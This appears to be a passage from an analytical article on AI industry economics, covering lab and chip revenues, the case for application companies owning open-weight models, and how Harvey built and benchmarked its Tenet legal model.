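| Nvidia (chips) | Three months to 25 October 2026 | $115.8bn | $77.5bn profit | 67% |
| Anthropic (lab) | Three months to 30 September 2026 | $17.0bn | $0.6bn loss | −3% |
| OpenAI (lab) | 2025 | $13.1bn | $20.9bn loss | −160% |

Falling token prices haven't meant low revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so growth in usage added roughly ten times as much as the cuts removed. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's total revenue was only $1.4 billion.

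Profit is harder to judge. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) put Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 at $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing, not to selling tokens. The operating loss in the table is a better guide, though it includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic had an operating margin of 15 percent, down from 19 percent the quarter before. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) noted that the second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one in the past seven.

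Anthropic's compute spending suggests that the price war has been survivable. In the first nine months of 2025 the company spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $2.5 billion. In the same period a year later, by Sacra's figures, it spent $18.8 billion and took in $33.2 billion, so compute fell from 172 percent of revenue to 57 percent. The spending includes training new models, so the margin on answering customers' requests must be higher than these figures imply. A lab that stopped training could look very profitable until its rivals released a better model.

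Huang and Grady were therefore right that labs would struggle to make money, but apparently not for the reason they gave. Customers have paid the labs a great deal, and the labs have passed most of it to their suppliers. Nvidia's operating profit for one quarter was more than four times Anthropic's revenue. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, so OpenAI probably paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

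Investors are covering part of Anthropic's compute bill. The company owes $69.8 billion for compute and infrastructure in the year to September 2027, about four times its third-quarter revenue, and raised $81.3 billion in its November stock-market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated that Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of the $630 billion in contracts listed in its first filing. A sharp fall in token prices would hurt the company far more if usage stopped growing.

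The evidence is thinnest for application companies, which matter most to Huang's argument. Harvey, Sierra and Factory are private and don't publish accounts like Anthropic's, so the available figures are estimates by investors and analysts. Azhar thought most of the value still went to the companies that host AI in their data centres. The labs' share had risen from 9 to 11 percent in the year to early 2026, and applications were gaining too. He called this a normal pattern for a maturing technology but wasn't sure AI would follow it to the end.

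Agrawal put revenue at $300 billion for chips, $150 billion for infrastructure and $100 billion for applications, and was sure that the order would eventually reverse, as he believes it has in every earlier technology cycle. His firm has backed OpenAI and the application company Glean, and helped lead Anthropic's May funding round, so it would gain from the reversal. His $100 billion for applications also appears to include the labs, since he had no separate layer for models and had just put the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini at $80–85 billion. That would leave $15–20 billion for all other application companies, many of which still have to pay the labs for inference out of their share.

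## Why did Huang begin urging some application companies to own their models?

In 2024 Huang and Grady thought it made economic sense for labs to "stop at the API" and leave finished products to other companies. But by August 2026 OpenAI had hired the founder of Ironclad, a contract-management company, to run its own legal business, and Anthropic had released a document-review plug-in for lawyers, according to 新智元's *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Harvey was renting models from both labs, and its co-founder Gabe Pereyra reportedly regarded them as future competitors. That summer Huang began telling application companies to consider owning some of the models they had been renting.

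### Can a lab outspend everyone who builds on it?

Early in 2026, Martin Casado and Sarah Wang, who invest in AI companies at Andreessen Horowitz, had described a much worse outcome for application companies. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*, Wang described the cycle labs now follow. A lab raises money, spends it on computing power and gets a better model. It puts the model into its own product, such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, wins users and raises more money.

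Casado thought that if a lab can raise more than all the companies that build on its model combined, it could take their markets whether or not its model was generally intelligent. If a hundred application companies each have $100 million to spend, a lab with $10 billion can match every one of them.

Casado said a lab can produce a better model within a year with a team of 10 or 20. Software companies couldn't easily do this in the past, because however much money they raised, they had to wait for their engineers. A lab also knows what its API customers are using, and it can subsidise its own product while charging them more for the same model.

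Anthropic's $81.3 billion stock-market listing in November makes the fundraising half of this argument look realistic. The other half is harder, because matching a hundred application companies also takes salespeople, and staff who will load a law firm's templates and train its associates. Wang similarly expected the value in tasks that models already do well enough to come from services and implementation. She offered law as an example, then wondered whether it was a good one, since models were still getting better at it.

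Casado also described the opposite future, in which other developers quickly match every new model and the market splits among many companies. He thought labs made money on their last model, but not enough to cover training the next, so they were "borrowing against the future". If investors stopped funding them, he thought, the other developers would catch up. He said nobody knew which future was coming.

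His example of an application company defending itself was Cursor, a coding product his firm has backed. Cursor started with its users and their data, then trained a model he called almost state-of-the-art, at a hundredth of the usual cost or less. That summer, Huang advised that more companies try this.

### "Own Your Intelligence"

Huang gave her talk around late July 2026. In it she discusses Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released that month. The essay followed in August. It was not on Sequoia Capital's home page on the 11th, but it was on the firm's site by the 26th.

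Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning Moonshot publishes its weights, the parameters set during training. Other companies can download them, run the model on hardware they choose and train it further. With Claude or GPT, the lab keeps the weights and sells access. Open weights alone don't meet the standard definition of open source, which also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required information.

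Huang gave the audience four reasons to own a model:

- **Cost.** Inference bills grow with a product's popularity, and companies with low or negative margins feel this first.
- **Speed.** A small model trained for one job can answer faster than a large general one.
- **Performance.** Companies used to accept worse answers when they chose open weights, but in 2026 a tuned open model could beat closed ones in its own domain.
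- **Independence.** Labs had been good partners, but companies wanted "their own set of independent legs to stand on".

In the essay she added proprietary data, which a company might not want to share with a lab.

Huang advised companies to decide whether to own or rent a model separately for each part of a product. Companies still mostly rent models for coding agents, because they want strong results from the start and can tolerate slow responses. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, must respond instantly and makes so many requests that the cost adds up, so most autocomplete models now run on weights the company controls. Biology companies were also moving to their own models because their data is so valuable.

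Huang's advice was much more careful than the slogan, "not your weights, not your product". She wrote that owning was "not a mandate nor a recommendation to get off the labs", and that frontier APIs were still the right choice for many workloads. Most large companies seem to agree. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) put three providers' share of production API use by American enterprises at about 88 percent, though that figure excludes models that companies run themselves.

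Independence is also only partial. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. A company can keep the weights it has already downloaded, but it depends on someone else to release the next version. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

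### When does owning pay?

A hypothetical company pays a lab $0.40 per task. Running its own model would cost $0.10 per task, plus $3 million a year for researchers, training and data. Owning the model would save $0.30 per task, so it would be cheaper overall if the company handled more than 10 million tasks a year.

A cut in the rental price moves the break-even point quickly:

| Rental price per task | Saved per task by owning | Tasks a year needed to break even |
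|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | $0.30 | 10 million |
| $0.25 | $0.15 | 20 million |
| $0.16 | $0.06 | 50 million |
| $0.10 | Nothing | Never |

A company with 15 million tasks saves $1.5 million a year at the first price and loses $750,000 at the second. Cheaper chips would also lower the cost of running its own model. But if both prices halve, to $0.20 and $0.05, the break-even point still doubles to 20 million tasks, because the researchers cost as much as before.

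The relevant rental price is the price of the cheapest model good enough for the task. That price has fallen fastest for companies that don't need the best model. Owning a model can also help a company that keeps renting from a lab, because it can threaten to leave when they negotiate.

Harvey is probably large enough for owning a model to make financial sense. 新智元 reported that Harvey processed 13 trillion tokens a month. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $13 million a month, or about 45 percent of revenue at the $350 million annual rate that The Next Web gives as a minimum. Training the legal model Harvey announced in August 2026 took about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months. If each chip cost $5 an hour, also an assumption, the computing would have cost about $1.1 million, excluding pay for the researchers and the lawyers who wrote the training material.

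### How Harvey built a legal model

Huang used Harvey as her main example. Sequoia has invested in it, as have Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI. She told founders that a team of seven there had done a surprising amount of research, though Harvey also relied on at least half a dozen outside companies for data, training and computing.

Her technical plan has four steps, and the first is to build evaluations. An evaluation gives the model a task and the documents it needs, then grades the result. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks across 24 practice areas, and experts wrote over 75,000 criteria for grading them. Huang wanted companies to build evaluations before deciding whether to own a model, since they can't otherwise tell whether their own model is better than a rented one.

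The second step is to build a good harness, which can also send each request to the model best suited to it. If the legal assistant misses a clause because the harness didn't give the model the right contract, training the model won't help.

Post-training comes third. Lin Qiao, who founded Fireworks, chose the method according to the model's problem. A model that lacks facts needs better documents, not training. One that uses the wrong format can learn from correct examples. She recommended reinforcement learning for a model that does a specialised task badly, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original, for one that is too slow or expensive.

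The last step is to keep learning from use. If a lawyer undoes an edit or asks for the same clause again, the company can turn that failure into a new test or fix whatever was missing from the harness. This is close to the flywheel of 2022, but Harvey can't run most of it because it can't train on clients' documents. In *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Harvey co-founder Pereyra recalled offering to train models for law firms. The firms asked for proof that it worked, but refused when he asked to see their data.

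He got around this by inventing the data. Before an acquisition, the buyer's lawyers read the target company's data room, which can hold 10,000 contracts. Pereyra's brother, a lawyer at Harvey, wrote down the problems he wanted to hide, such as a missing contract or two contracts that contradicted each other, and then had an AI model generate a data room containing them. Since Harvey knew what was hidden, it could check whether a model's report included every problem.

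On 20 August Harvey announced Tenet, its first post-trained open-weight model, built with Fireworks from Kimi K3. They gave the model about 1,750 invented assignments, each with a short request from a partner, a file of documents and a grading checklist. The model attempted each assignment eight times, and another model graded the attempts. Training then made Tenet more likely to repeat the choices behind the better attempts, with a small preference for concise work.

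### Do tuned models beat the frontier?

Tenet completed almost twice as many of the benchmark's held-out tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points, which implies a rise from around 10 percent to just under 20. It still ranked second, behind a general model, so Harvey's own headline test doesn't quite support the claim that tuned open models beat the frontier.

Tenet came first on the benchmark's contracts version, 2 points ahead of Kimi K3. But the held-out set has 50 tasks, so 2 points is one task. Harvey also ran all the contracts tests itself because no public leaderboard existed.

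Some of the gains on other benchmarks may come from the harness. On a corporate legal work test from the data company Mercor, Kimi K3 scored 58.8 percent in Mercor's harness and 67.5 percent in Harvey's, with no extra training. Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness but compared the result with other models' published scores from Mercor's harness. Harvey disclosed this and said its harness helped some rival models and hurt others.

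The results on narrower jobs are more convincing. Harvey's Review Table product extracts the same types of information from each of up to 10,000 documents. Harvey and Applied Compute trained another open model, GLM-5.2, for this job alone. Its answers scored 3.6 points higher than those of the strongest alternatives and its citations 12.1 points higher, at about a tenth of the cost. The job fits Huang's advice well because it is repetitive and high-volume.

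Harvey's test on data rooms measured the effects of the harness and the training separately. The best standard setup met 43.8 percent of the grading criteria. A new harness, in which GLM-5.2 could delegate reading to other agents, raised that to 46.1 percent. Training the model to use the harness raised it to 60.1 percent, mainly because GLM-5.2 had been delegating too little. A company that could only prompt a rented model might have struggled to fix this.

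These are still a company's results on its own tests, and Huang had urged founders to publish research partly as "excellent technical marketing". Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) is a more independent check, because Vals runs Harvey's benchmark on many companies' models. Its November results don't include Tenet:

| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | $10.55 |
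| Muse Spark Open | 25.0% | $13.63 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | $7.33 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | $4.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% | $21.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | $19.37 |

Even without legal tuning, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's two best models. Huang was therefore right, at least in this domain, that a company can start from an open model close to the frontier. But if Tenet's 9-point gain carried over, it would score around 22 percent, behind Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Spark Open, which anyone can download. This is a rough guess because Vals has changed its setup since August.

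Scores also depend heavily on how the tester runs the benchmark. Moonshot's Kimi site cites another independent version, by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which the untuned Kimi K3 came first with 26.7 percent, about twice its Vals score.

The low pass rates can make the models look worse than they are, because one missed criterion fails a whole task. Gemini 4 Argon met 96 percent of individual criteria. With 50 criteria per task and independent errors, that rate would produce a perfect result only about 15 percent of the time. But the last few percent matter a lot, because a lawyer who doesn't know which criterion the model missed has to check all of them.

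### The treadmill

Harvey had already tried owning a model once, but scrapped that custom legal model after Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat it on Harvey's own benchmark, according to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*. Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat* dates this to mid-2025. Harvey apparently had a product without its own weights. It then combined rented models with legal workflows and grew from $50 million in annual recurring revenue at the end of 2024 to $150 million by November 2025, as Sacra's *Implementation beats model training in legal AI* reports.

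Casado thought specialised coding models had failed in a similar way. He said programmers' requests also involve web searches, regulations and general conversation, so a good coding model has to be good at everything.

Huang wrote that tuning an open model "used to be a treadmill" because the next frontier release would erase months of work. She thought this had changed because open models now started close to the frontier, and companies such as Fireworks and Mercor sold the tools and data needed to improve them.

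The first change makes tuning more useful today, but labs will keep releasing new models. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones and said the gap "resets every release cycle". A legal model that leads in August may face a better general model by November, as Tenet probably does.

The second change is a better answer because it makes starting again cheaper. Harvey's tests and invented data rooms aren't tied to Kimi K3, so Harvey can use them to train a better open model when one arrives. It has already experimented with several open models. The tests and training data therefore remain useful longer than the weights, so Huang probably names the wrong asset in her slogan.

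Pereyra puts models that Harvey has trained through the same checks as rented ones before they reach customers. He had seen models do very well on benchmarks and then perform badly in a general assistant. A model trained on data rooms might be worse at drafting emails, and Harvey can't look at customers' work to find out how often they ask for each kind of task.

The Next Web overstated the change when it wrote that Harvey "has stopped renting the thing its business depends on". Tenet is a research preview, and Pereyra planned to offer a model like it alongside closed ones. Harvey had added Claude Opus 5 to its product only four weeks earlier.

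Tuned models can become commodities too. In October a rival, Ivo, released a model trained for long contract work that anyone can download and build on for free, according to a company press release published by LawFuel, *Ivo Becomes The First Legal AI Company* (2026). If Ivo's model is good, other legal start-ups can use it as the starting point for their own.

### Whose data?

Huang's 2026 position brings back much of the "little brain" idea from 2022. When she and Grady gave up on most data moats in 2023, they made an exception for specialised, hard-to-get data. Law firms' files fit that exception, but they belong to the firms and their clients.

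Pereyra said the goal was to help every law firm adapt a model to its own work, rather than to build the best legal model. The system would improve with each case the firm handled, while protecting clients' information. He hadn't solved this, and called it a huge technical and operational challenge.

If Harvey succeeds, its customers may be harder to lose, because a law firm that switches to another assistant might have to train a new system. But the most valuable data would still belong to the firm. Huang's essay cites a warning from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that companies give a frontier lab their knowledge as well as their money. A law firm could raise the same objection to Harvey and ask to keep the weights.
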